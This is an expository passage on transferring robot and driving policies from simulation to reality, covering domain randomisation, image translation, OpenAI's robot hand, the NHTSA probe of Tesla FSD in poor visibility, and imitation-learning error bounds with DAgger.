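Training adjusts a network to use whatever patterns in its images help predict the right output. Suppose the way a simulator stores shapes gives every simulated chair slightly ragged edges. A network can learn to recognise chairs partly by those edges, because the cue always works in training. Engineers call a cue a shortcut if it predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. A photograph of a real chair lacks the ragged edges, so the later layers of the network receive combinations of values they never received in training.

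*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) tested segmentation models, networks that outline and name the objects in an image, on both simulated and real images. The models were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false detections. A model trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on other simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. A model trained on real photographs scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones. The second model's smaller drop may reflect the greater variety of real photographs, although the two models also differed in design.

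A policy that acts on images unlike those it was trained on has to handle the difference at every step. If it misses a doorway and turns the wrong way, the next image comes from a place it would not otherwise have gone.

### Searching for objects in six homes

Gervet and colleagues tested which kinds of navigation system still work when the images change from simulated to real. They had a Stretch, a light wheeled robot with a colour and depth camera, look for a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed in homes it had no map of. A search succeeded if the robot stopped within a metre of the object, and failed after 200 steps or more than 20 collisions.

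The team compared three systems. The classical one outlines objects with a segmentation model, marks them on a floor map and drives to the nearest unexplored area until it finds the target. The modular one differs only in that a learned policy uses the map to select where to search next, such as a likely bedroom when the target is a bed. Conventional software plans the route in both. The end-to-end system has no map. Its network turns the camera image, depth and object outlines directly into a movement, such as 25 centimetres forward or a 30-degree turn. It learned from 80,000 human demonstrations in the simulator.

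Each system made 60 searches across six homes. The simulated results come from 1,093 searches in 20 scanned homes.

| System | Learned parts | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Object recognition | 78% | 80% |
| Modular | Object recognition and choice of where to search | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end, as tested in the homes | Everything from image to movement | 48% | 23% |

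Gervet and colleagues describe the end-to-end result as a fall from 77 to 23 percent, but those figures come from two different versions of the policy. The version that scored 77 percent in simulation ran in only one real home, not all six, and failed all ten of its searches there.

Those ten searches are the best evidence in the study because the team had scanned that home and could repeat them in simulation, where the same version succeeded in eight. It failed in the real home partly because it had trained with a 79-degree camera view, while the robot's camera covers only 42 degrees. But a second version, trained with the robot's own camera settings, succeeded in seven of the simulated searches and still failed all ten real ones. The rooms, targets and starting points were identical, so the layout of the home cannot explain the difference. The images probably explain most of it, though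 the real robot's movements were also less exact.

Two further changes seemed to help on the robot. With a segmentation model trained on photographs, the policy found one target in ten searches. When the team also left out a final stage of reinforcement learning in the simulator, it found three, and they used this version in the six homes. Three successes in ten searches are too few to be sure of an improvement over none. The simulated scores, which are based on far more searches, fell with every change, from 77 to 71, 61 and finally 48 percent. Choosing the version with the highest simulated score would have meant using one that never found a target in the real home.

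The modular system transferred well because its learned search policy receives a map instead of camera images. The map's 5-centimetre squares are labelled "bed", "obstacle" or "explored", and it looks much the same whether it is built from real or simulated images. The segmentation model does receive camera images, but it was trained on real photographs, and the team could replace it without retraining anything else. The modular system succeeded 54 times and the classical system 48, a small difference that could be due to chance.

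Even this system failed for different reasons in the real world and in simulation. Five of its six real failures came from the depth sensor. In some, noise made a doorway appear blocked on the map, and in others the sensor misread a reflective surface. Depth readings in the simulator were perfect, and more than half of the simulated failures came from objects that the scanning process had made hard to recognise. So a simulator can predict a success rate fairly well even if its failures lead engineers to fix the wrong problems. When Gervet and colleagues added the simulator's standard depth noise to the end-to-end policy's training, its real performance got worse, presumably because the noise did not resemble that of the robot's camera.

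The comparison does not show whether the modular design itself matters or only the simplified input. Gervet and colleagues did not test an end-to-end policy that receives object outlines without the colour image, and such a policy might also transfer well.

### Translating real images into simulated ones

Another way to protect a policy from unfamiliar images is to translate them into a familiar form. In *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018) applied this to a robot arm that picks objects out of a tray using a single over-the-shoulder camera. They rendered each simulated scene twice, once with random textures and lighting and once in a plain standard form with uniform colours and a fixed lamp. They then trained a network to turn the random version into the plain one. They used no real photographs to train it, but expected it to translate a photograph as if it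 were another random version. The grasping policy received both the translated image and the original.

The team tested every policy on objects absent from training, with 102 attempts per robot on several robots.

| Training images | Success in simulation | Success on real robots | After 5,000 real practice grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 99% | 21% | 30% |
| Mild random variation | 98% | 37% | 85% |
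| Medium random variation | 98% | 35% | 77% |
| Heavy random variation | 98% | 33% | 85% |
| Translated to the plain form | 99% | 70% | 91% |

All five policies were almost perfect in simulation, so their simulated scores could not be used to predict which would transfer. The policy trained directly on heavily varied simulation succeeded 33 percent of the time in the real world. Using the same variation to train the translation network raised this to 70 percent. The simulated physics was the same, so the improvement came from how the system handled images. The remaining failures could be due to physics, vision or both. A policy trained on 580,000 real grasps and no simulation succeeded 87 percent of the time.

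The translation also introduced a new failure. When the gripper closed on nothing, a policy trained on real grasps would reopen it and try again. With translated images the arm rarely did this, because they contained small smudges that the policy could not distinguish from a small object. The behaviour returned after the 5,000 real practice grasps, perhaps because the policy learned to rely on the original image for that part of the view.

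Bewley, Rigley and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, used image translation to teach a car to steer. In a simulator with cartoon-like country roads, a simple program kept a virtual car in its lane and supplied the correct steering for every image. The team also recorded about 58,000 real images without steering data. One network learned to convert images between the two styles through a shared internal code, and a second learned to steer from that code. Training the two together made the code more likely to retain information needed for steering, such as the curve of the road.

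They tested the result on a private one-lane road 250 metres long, at 10 kilometres per hour and with no traffic. The car drove 3 kilometres without the safety driver stepping in. A policy taken straight from the simulator averaged 9 metres between interventions, less than the 23 metres achieved by holding the wheel straight. Translating each real image into the simulated style for a separately trained policy gave 10 metres, and training a policy on simulated images translated into the real style gave 28. On recorded footage, however, when the team weighted gentle and sharp bends equally, the policy with the 28-metre average had about half the steering error of the one that drove 3 kilometres.

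The 3 kilometres were twelve lengths of a single road, and the real training images apparently came from that road, so the result is little evidence of how the car would drive on unfamiliar ones. Bewley and colleagues also drove on side streets in Cambridge, where the car generally steered well only if the translation was right. When the network translated a parked car into footpath, the safety driver had to take over.

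### Simulators built from real footage

Developers can now make simulators look more realistic by reconstructing real places from photographs or video. The software adjusts a three-dimensional model until its rendering from each camera position matches the photograph taken there, and can then render the scene from new positions. This captures real textures and lighting that an artist would otherwise have to imitate by hand. In their 2026 survey, Aljalbout and colleagues find these methods particularly effective for appearance, but report a considerable gap when software tries to infer from video how objects move. A reconstructed kitchen can therefore look right even if its drawers slide the wrong way or don't open.

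Realistic scenes alone do not remove the visual gap between simulation and reality. Gervet's study used simulated homes scanned from real ones, as did the benchmark for the search method that Chua and colleagues ran on Spot in 2026. The blur and distortion that hid the wheelie bins came from the camera's motion, which even a good model of the room does not include.

A learned world model is a network trained on recordings to predict the next sensor readings from the previous ones and the chosen action. A policy can practise inside these predictions without an explicit three-dimensional scene. Waymo's World Model, a 2026 example from driving, can generate scenes with tornadoes and elephants. Because the network learns from real recordings, it can reproduce glare and blur that nobody programmed. But it can also produce a convincing image of the wrong outcome, such as a car that stops too quickly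 on ice. Engineers can check its predictions of ordinary traffic against recordings held back from training, but they may have no such recording of a tornado.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Real images can also differ from one day to the next. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes under human supervision, monitors the road with cameras alone. NHTSA has been investigating crashes in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust impaired those cameras. The case concerns degraded sensing on the road, and the agency's files contain no evidence that a simulator caused it.

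NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. By 18 March 2026, when it closed the evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, it had counted nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the preliminary evaluation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. The engineering analysis adds newer cars, for a total of 3,203,754, and NHTSA will also examine six more incidents that may be related. These totals count cars equipped with FSD, and the nine crashes do not give a crash rate. Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, so NHTSA believes that some may have gone unreported.

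The alleged defect is in the system that should detect when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the view or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A warning about fog has to come when the fog appears, because by the time an obstacle is visible it may be too late to stop. Suppose that fog limits visibility to 100 metres, the distance at which an object keeps only 5 percent of its contrast. A car 50 metres away then keeps about 22 percent. A driver travelling at 108 kilometres per hour who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard will stop after about 109 metres.

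The warning system also seems to be partly learned. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks how many training examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used for two versions of the system, and what score triggers it. A monitor trained on too few foggy images could miss fog for the same reason that the driving network misses a car. Lowering the trigger score would catch more real cases but also cause more false alarms and needless braking, and NHTSA asks about updates meant to reduce them. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

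The files do not show how much of the driving software in each crash was learned. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, before Tesla switched to a single neural network in version 12. Tesla reported the crash to the agency in June 2024 and began work on an improved warning system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

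The investigation appears to still be open in December 2026. Tesla's reply to the July letter was due on 12 August. On 5 December, the Chinese motoring account 试驾备忘录 (2026), in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, treated the case as unresolved, although the article is labelled as AI-generated. The engineering analysis could still lead NHTSA to seek a recall, a possibility TTNews reported in March.

### The dispute over radar and lidar

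Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that when sensors give conflicting readings, the ambiguity is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. According to 试驾备忘录, Tesla also developed a high-resolution radar and fitted it to some cars, but dropped it on the grounds that it added more noise than useful signal. The argument has some force, because ordinary car radar locates objects only coarsely. It can mistake a bridge over the road for a stopped lorry, and a car that relies on it may brake unnecessarily.

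Tesla also says better processing can solve the problem. On an April 2025 earnings call, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the loss of vision in glare. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed image, which could preserve faint detail near the sun. But this could not recover detail where light has pushed the sensor to its maximum reading, or where dust has scattered the light before it reaches the lens.

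Other sensors can complement cameras because they fail under different conditions. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. Sunlight does not affect radar, which also measures distance and closing speed directly. Lidar supplies its own light and gives much finer detail than radar, though fog and dust scatter its pulses too. Most large Chinese carmakers combine several sensors, according to 试驾备忘录, and lidar has become cheap enough for cars that sell for around 100,000 yuan. Disagreement between sensors may also be the only sign that one of them has stopped working properly.

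Musk's position may have been less firm in private. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a 快科技 article relaying reporting by the news site Electrek, says he conceded in messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would beat cameras alone, but held that no available radar was good enough. It also says he overruled engineers who had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency now wants the tests and correspondence behind it. NHTSA's letter does not describe the document's contents, so the title alone is weak evidence.

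The nine crashes cannot settle the dispute, because nobody has shown how the same cars would have performed with radar in the same glare or dust. In the July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for measurements that could narrow the dispute. It asks how far away the sensors can detect and classify an object in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and how accurately they measure the object's speed in each.

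## Training on randomised simulations, and where that stops working

Engineers can correct a simulator's physics or images only where they know what is wrong. Domain randomisation lets them train a policy without knowing the right values, by varying the simulator so widely that, if the method works, the policy can handle the real world as one more variation.

### How domain randomisation works and how it fails

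Developers begin by listing the quantities they are unsure of, such as friction, mass or the brightness of the lamps, and choose a range for each. At the start of every simulated attempt, the program draws a value for each quantity and runs the policy in the resulting world. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to earn more reward across many such worlds. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, train the policy π to maximise

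E_μ∼ρ [ E_τ∼p(τ | π, μ) [ Σ r(s, a) ] ]

Here μ is the list of drawn values, ρ is the distribution they come from, and τ is one attempt by the policy in that version of the simulator. The inner average is the policy's expected reward in one version, and the outer average covers all versions. The formula does not include the real robot, so a high score is informative about the robot only if some of the simulated versions behave much like it.

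Suppose a robot has to slide a puck one metre with a single shove. The distance a puck slides is inversely proportional to the friction coefficient, so a shove that is right for a coefficient of 0.3 sends the puck 1.5 metres at 0.2 and 0.75 metres at 0.4. If the real table has a coefficient of 0.6, outside the training range, the same shove sends the puck only half a metre. Training on randomised simulations also fails if reality differs in a way that nobody varied. If every simulated table was level and the real one slopes, the puck drifts sideways, and varying the friction does not prepare the policy for that. Random pushes during training similarly failed to make up for a wrong motor model in Tan and colleagues' four-legged robot.

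Too wide a range causes different problems. With friction coefficients from 0.1 to 0.5, the same shove sends the puck anywhere from 0.6 to 3 metres, and no single shove works well across the whole range. If the rules allow repeated contact, training will favour small nudges, which are slow but work at any friction, so the policy becomes overcautious. If the range is wider still, early attempts may almost never succeed, and the algorithm gets too little reward to learn from.

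### Finding objects and pushing a puck

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues used randomised simulated images to train a network to locate a geometric object on a table from a single webcam picture. They covered every simulated surface with random flat colours, gradients or checks, changed the lamps, shifted the camera by several centimetres and added up to ten other objects. They did not try to make the images realistic. On 480 real photographs, the network's average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. The error was largest, at 3.2 centimetres, for a tetrahedron partly hidden behind another object.

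That accuracy was enough for a robot to grasp objects in clutter, although the network only reported positions and did not control the arm. Tobin and colleagues kept the simulated table at one height because a single picture from an uncalibrated camera does not show how far away an object is. The network would presumably misjudge positions on a taller table.

Peng and colleagues randomised the simulated physics while training a policy to control a seven-jointed arm that pushed a puck to a random target. They varied 95 quantities, including the mass of each arm segment, the puck's friction, the height of the table and the time between actions. They gave the policy a memory so that it could use the puck's response to one push to decide how hard to push next. They report that it performed about as well on the real arm as in simulation, without further training and despite large calibration errors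 in the simulator.

### OpenAI's robot hand

A robot hand that turns an object with its fingers constantly makes and breaks contact, and contact is what simulators model worst. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI trained a policy for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a tendon-driven humanoid hand with five fingers. The hand had to turn a block to a series of random target orientations. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets.

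The policy used the positions of the fingertips and the block to choose small changes in the joint angles, which conventional controllers carried out. A motion-capture system tracked the fingertips and, in most trials, the block. In the other trials, a second network estimated the block's position from three ordinary cameras. The team did not use the hand's own touch sensors, because their readings vary with temperature and air pressure in ways that are hard to simulate.

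Andrychowicz and colleagues measured the robot hand, then varied the simulator around the measured values. Masses ranged from 50 to 150 percent of the estimate and friction from 70 to 130 percent. The team also added effects the simulator lacked, such as slack in the motors, delays, brief losses of tracking and small random forces on the block. To find out which of these changes mattered, they trained five policies with different changes left out and gave each ten trials on the robot.

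| Randomisation in training | Median targets reached | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13 | 18.8 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No variation in physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| No added effects, such as delays | 2 | 3.5 |
| None | 0 | 1.1 |

The team alternated between the policies during testing, so wear on the hand cannot explain the differences. They trained only one policy for each condition, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but the losses in the last three rows are large. Simulated sensor noise mattered little here because motion capture is very precise. When cameras tracked the block instead, training without the noise cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

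The best of the five policies was erratic, reaching 50 targets in one trial and one in another. Its median in simulation was 50, the maximum, so randomisation left a large gap between simulated and real performance. Some failures came from things the randomisation did not cover. The edge of the block sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand did not have. With a ball, the hand managed only a few turns in a row, and the team suspects this was because they had not randomised anything related to rolling. With randomisation, the policy also needed about 100 years of simulated practice to reach a level that took about three years without it.

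The policy later proved sensitive to ordinary hardware changes. OpenAI extended the rubber on the fingertips, upgraded the tendons and rebuilt the cage around the robot. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 2018 policy's mean then fell from 18.8 targets to 4.0. A new policy, trained in an improved simulator with the old randomisation ranges, averaged 42.5 targets in simulation and 2.7 on the robot. The team attributes this to the ranges, which engineers had tuned by hand to the earlier version of the robot.

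### Automatic randomisation

Akkaya and colleagues replaced the hand-set ranges with an algorithm, automatic domain randomisation (ADR). ADR starts from a single simulator with measured values and keeps a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. It repeatedly picks one quantity, fixes it at one of its limits, draws all the others at random and records how well the policy does. After enough runs at that limit, it averages the results. If the average is above a set threshold, ADR moves the limit outwards, and if it is below a second, lower threshold, ADR moves the limit back in. This way, the policy practises on harder variations only once it can handle easier ones.

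The team measured how far the ranges had spread with the average

H = (1/d) Σ ln( high_i − low_i )

where d is the number of quantities and high_i and low_i are the limits of quantity i. An increase of 0.7 in H means that the ranges have roughly doubled in width on average. By the end of training, simulated gravity ran from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although the real value barely varies.

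On the block task, the fairest comparison is between two policies, one using ADR and the other hand-set ranges, that trained for two weeks with otherwise the same settings. The ADR policy averaged 13.3 targets on the robot, compared with 2.7 for the other, even though it scored slightly lower in simulation (40.5 against 42.5). The simulated test, which used the hand-set ranges, therefore ranked the two policies in the wrong order. Another ADR policy, which trained for much longer and on more computers, averaged 32.0 on the robot. It had wider ranges and more training, so the result doesn't show how much the wider ranges contributed.

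Starting with wide randomisation ranges did not work as well. Policies trained from scratch on fixed ranges learned more slowly when the ranges were wider. Wider variation does not always improve transfer either. James and colleagues' grasping policies did no better on real robots when trained on heavily varied images than when trained on mildly varied ones.

### The Rubik's Cube trials

A Rubik's Cube is much harder to simulate than a block, because its 26 visible pieces rub, jam and snap into place. Akkaya and colleagues calibrated their model of the cube only roughly and relied on automatic domain randomisation (ADR) to compensate for the inaccuracies. The policy trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

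A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, calculated the moves needed to solve the puzzle, and the policy only carried them out. At each step it either flipped the whole cube to bring a different face to the top or rotated the top face by 90 degrees. A vision network estimated the cube's position and orientation. In most of the experiments, sensors inside a modified cube measured the angle of each face and sent it by Bluetooth.

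Randomisation cut the vision network's average error in the cube's orientation from 129 degrees to 7.8 degrees on real images. On simulated images, the error rose from 4 degrees to 6.5 degrees.

In the main test, each policy had ten trials at the same sequence of 43 steps, made up of 26 face rotations and 17 flips. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is physically as hard as solving it and easier to set up. No cube position needs more than 26 quarter turns to solve, so OpenAI presents the full sequence as the hardest case. Completing 22 steps counted as half the sequence, equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 rotations.

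| Training | Source of face angles | Average steps completed | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| ADR, several months | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

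Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 5 to 50 percent. The low figure partly reflects the length of the sequence. If all 43 steps were equally reliable, a 20 percent success rate would mean that each step succeeds about 96 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, the hand would finish about 65 percent of its attempts. In practice, the hand dropped the cube more often near the start of a trial and after it had been stuck on one rotation for a while. The team suspects that in both cases the policy's memory held too little information about how the cube moves.

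The researchers also disturbed the real hand in ways they had not included in training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several flips and rotations under each condition, but the researchers did not measure the success rate, so it is unknown how much performance dropped.

The team measured how the policy responded to disturbances in 10,000 simulated trials. The first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the team erased the policy's memory partway through, flips slowed and then sped up again. When they disabled a joint, the failure rate jumped and then gradually fell. The policy was evidently adjusting to the hand and cube as it went, although it never fully compensated for a disabled joint.

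### The dispute over what OpenAI had shown

The work impressed roboticists. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* quotes Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, who had not expected even the 2018 block-turning to work. But the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused OpenAI of overstating the result. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reports his objections that a ready-made algorithm had solved the puzzle, both the hand and the cube were modified, success on the hardest scrambles was low, and the skill had not been extended to other objects. He suggested a title about manipulating a cube instead of solving it.

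The objection about the algorithm is a fair complaint about the title, but it doesn't weaken the robotics result, because knowing which face to turn next doesn't help the fingers turn it. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the announcement that Marcus was criticising, names Kociemba's algorithm as the source of the solution steps.

The sensors matter more, because the announcement gives success rates of 60 and 20 percent without mentioning that both depended on the sensor-equipped cube. When cameras alone tracked the cube, the rates were 20 percent and zero. Marcus pointed out the zero, and Wojciech Zaremba, who led OpenAI's robotics work, replied "Not true Gary". The published trials support Marcus, although zero successes in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30 percent. Even in the camera trials, the cube had notches cut into its centre stickers so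 that the network could detect how far each face had turned, and motion capture still tracked the fingertips.

OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team by July 2021 (Oitzman, 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research*), but other researchers still use automatic domain randomisation (ADR). *EigenDEXplore* (2026), for example, applies it to a benchmark in which a different robot hand repeatedly turns a large cube. The ranges of sensor noise, delays and physical properties widen as the policy improves.

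### Measuring the robot instead of guessing

System identification narrows the range of possible simulators. Engineers send the same commands to the robot and the simulator, compare the two movements, and search for the parameters μ that make them most alike:

μ* = argmin_μ Σ_t ‖ s_t,sim(μ) − s_t,real ‖²

When Akkaya and colleagues compared recordings of the real robot hand with their simulation, they found that the simulation lacked a mechanism. The two outer joints of each simulated finger bent together, whereas on the real finger the joint nearer the palm bent first. The team added simulated tendons and pulleys to reproduce this, then fitted the parameters. They found that these changes significantly improved performance.

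A recording of a robot's motion can help estimate only the parameters that affected that motion. A slow movement reveals little about forces that matter at high speed, and a heavier arm with a stronger motor may move exactly like a lighter arm with a weaker one. Shi describes SPI-Active, a method that chooses the robot's test movements to reveal as much as possible about the unknown parameters. Aljalbout and colleagues cite methods that combine measurement with randomisation, using real recordings to set the randomisation ranges so that the simulator varies only as much as the recordings leave uncertain.

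### Policies that infer hidden conditions

A walking robot cannot measure the friction of the next patch of floor in advance, but it can detect that its foot has just slipped. Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), a method for legged robots, trains a policy to use such clues in two stages. In the first, the simulator reveals the hidden conditions e, such as friction and terrain, to a "teacher" policy. An encoder network E compresses them into a short code z, which the policy π uses together with the robot's own state x to choose an action a:

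z = E(e),  a = π(x, z)

On the real robot e is unknown. In the second stage, still in simulation, another network φ therefore learns to estimate the code from h, a record of the last few moments of joint readings and actions:

ẑ = φ(h), trained to minimise ‖ ẑ − z ‖²

The robot then runs the same policy with the estimate ẑ in place of z. When a foot slips, the readings change, which changes the estimate and therefore the gait. A randomised policy without memory has to use one compromise gait on every floor, whereas this one can walk briskly on dry concrete and carefully on ice. The robot still has to take its first step onto the ice before it has any evidence that the floor has changed.

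Another option is a policy with a general-purpose memory, like those of Peng's puck-pusher and OpenAI's hand. Peng and colleagues argue that this avoids deciding beforehand which physical quantities the policy should estimate. In tests by Andrychowicz and colleagues, the hand reached a median of 13 targets with memory, while two versions without it reached 3 and 3.5, though the team ran these trials at different times. Memory made no difference in a simulator without randomisation, which suggests that it helped the policy identify the conditions it was in. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the team could predict from the contents of its memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average, and was right 80 percent of the time.

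Such policies adapt only within limits, because their networks stay fixed after training and the estimate ẑ can represent only conditions that resemble the simulated ones. Behdin and colleagues object that randomisation and system identification both assume developers can close the gap before the robot enters service, even though wear keeps changing the robot afterwards. OpenAI's 2018 policy had a memory, but its performance still collapsed after the changes to the hand.

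### Adding real data to simulated training

Co-training uses simulated and real examples in the same training run. A robot-arm policy might have 50 real demonstrations and 5,000 simulated ones. If training drew from them evenly, only 1 percent of its examples would be real, so developers can set the balance themselves:

L = α · L_real + (1 − α) · L_sim

L_real and L_sim are the policy's average errors on real and simulated data, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the real examples. The simulated data adds variety, while training on the real data discourages the policy from relying on cues that exist only in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues report that co-training has improved camera-based manipulation and helped train large general-purpose robot models. They also describe a variant that gives less weight to simulated experience where it conflicts with real recordings.

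Training can also continue on real robots after simulation. In James and colleagues' grasping experiments, a few thousand real attempts recovered most of the performance that the randomised policies had lost in transfer.

Developers can also build the simulator from real data. In real-to-sim reconstruction, software rebuilds a scene from photographs or video, works out which parts move, and assigns masses and friction. A policy then practises in that scene. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a version that starts with a policy trained on real data. Developers use it to train a teacher policy in the reconstructed scene, then train a student policy that uses cameras by combining practice in simulation with imitation of the real recordings.

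Reconstruction replaces many varied invented rooms with a close copy of one real room, which should help most if the robot will work in that room. But the software still can't reliably work out how doors and drawers move. An accurate layout was also not enough to make Gervet and colleagues' end-to-end policy work well in the home they had scanned.

### What transfers now, and the real data it needs

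Walking is the clearest success. Four-legged robots trained in simulation cross difficult terrain, and two-legged ones have followed. Shi's 2026 lecture includes a humanoid, trained with a system called OmniRetarget, that performs a wall flip while sensing only its own joints and body motion, rotating at up to 890 degrees per second. Another project, Perceptive Humanoid Parkour, adds perception of the surroundings and links several athletic skills. These demonstrations show what is possible, but the lecture gives no success rates, so they are weaker evidence of how often the skills work.

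Such policies still depend on real data. The humanoids learn their athletic movements from recordings of people, which software adapts to the robot's proportions. Shi explains that a reward is fairly easy to write for walking but not for handling objects, and that human recordings can show the robot what to do. The robot also has to be measured for system identification, and Aljalbout and colleagues list the same four-legged robots as successes of both that method and randomisation.

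The drones that beat human champions at racing also combined the two methods. More recently, researchers have flown racing drones at high speed using camera-based policies that had access to the drone's exact state during training but not in flight. These results concern fast flight by well-measured drones. Turbulence remains difficult because its course depends on differences too small for any simulator to match.

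Manipulation is less dependable. Aljalbout and colleagues cite successful transfers in rearranging objects on a table, assembling parts and working with two arms. Shi also shows a robot hand picking up a cup, turning a light bulb and unplugging a charger, using movements computed in simulation from human examples. The robot replays these movements without feedback, so the simulated contacts must have been fairly accurate for those objects. But the robot cannot adjust if the cup starts a few centimetres from its expected position.

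Policies trained only in simulation do not yet transfer reliably when they handle soft or unfamiliar objects or rely on colour images. Aljalbout and colleagues list realistic rendering, contact, deformation and differences between materials as unsolved problems. Walking transfers more easily than manipulation because a walking robot's body is well measured and stays the same, and the robot can often recover from a bad step. A robot arm encounters new objects of unknown weight and friction, and it may get only one chance before it drops them.

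## Imitated driving and the growth of small errors

A policy trained to copy good drivers is given few examples of how to recover from mistakes. It can match the recorded drivers closely and still leave the road, even if every recording comes from real driving.

### How a small error grows

Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings of a driver who keeps to the middle of the lane. When it drives by itself, it steers slightly too far left, and the car ends up 20 centimetres off centre. The recordings contain few images from that position, so the network's next output is less reliable. The car may then drift to 50 centimetres off centre, where the network has no examples at all. Researchers call this compounding error. The policy itself causes this distribution shift, because its steering takes the car to positions that the driver rarely or never reached.

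Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a run consists of T decisions, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and that the policy differs from the expert with an average probability of ε in the situations the expert encounters. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T² ε

In this formula, J is the expected total cost of a run (lower is better), π is the learned policy, and π* is the expert's policy.

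Suppose a car makes 1,000 decisions, which takes less than two minutes at ten decisions per second, with an average error rate of 0.0001. If errors have no later effect, the expected number of bad decisions per run is 0.1, while the bound is 100. If the car cannot recover from its first error, every decision from then on is bad. About 9.5 percent of runs contain an error, on average about halfway through, and each loses about 500 decisions, so the expected number rises to about 48. It reaches 100 if all the errors fall on the first decision, because 10 percent of runs then go wrong immediately and lose all 1,000 decisions.

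The cost of a run of T decisions can never exceed T, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) bounds the extra cost by the smaller of T and T²ε, up to a constant factor. With the same error rate, ε = 1 in 10,000, the two are equal at 10,000 decisions, or about 17 minutes of driving. From that point on, the bound no longer rules out failure at every step.

Real roads usually leave room to recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound that takes this into account:

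J(π) ≤ J(π*) + u T ε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always get back on course within a few steps, u might be 5, and the extra cost in the example is at most 0.5. On a cliff road, u could be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 100. But ε in this formula is the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into, so measuring it requires running the policy, not just recording an expert.

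### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), that collects the missing examples:

1. The expert performs the task while a program records each situation and the expert's action. The developers train a first policy on these recordings.
2. They run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the correct action.
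4. The developers add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds the expert can make some of the decisions. Otherwise a bad policy may fill the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach.

If the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to u T, at least one policy has an extra cost of about u T ε_N, plus a constant. Here ε_N is the lowest error rate a single policy of the chosen type can achieve across all the situations collected. If the network is too simple to copy the expert in both ordinary and unusual situations, ε_N stays high and further rounds do not help.

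Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The policy steered five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Recording more laps by a human player did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck against an obstacle, a position that never appeared in the demonstrations. Policies trained with DAgger got into the same position during training and learned to get out of it.

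Mistakes in a game do no harm, but on a road, step 2 means letting a partly trained policy drive, and step 3 requires a person to judge how far they would have turned the wheel of a car they were not controlling.

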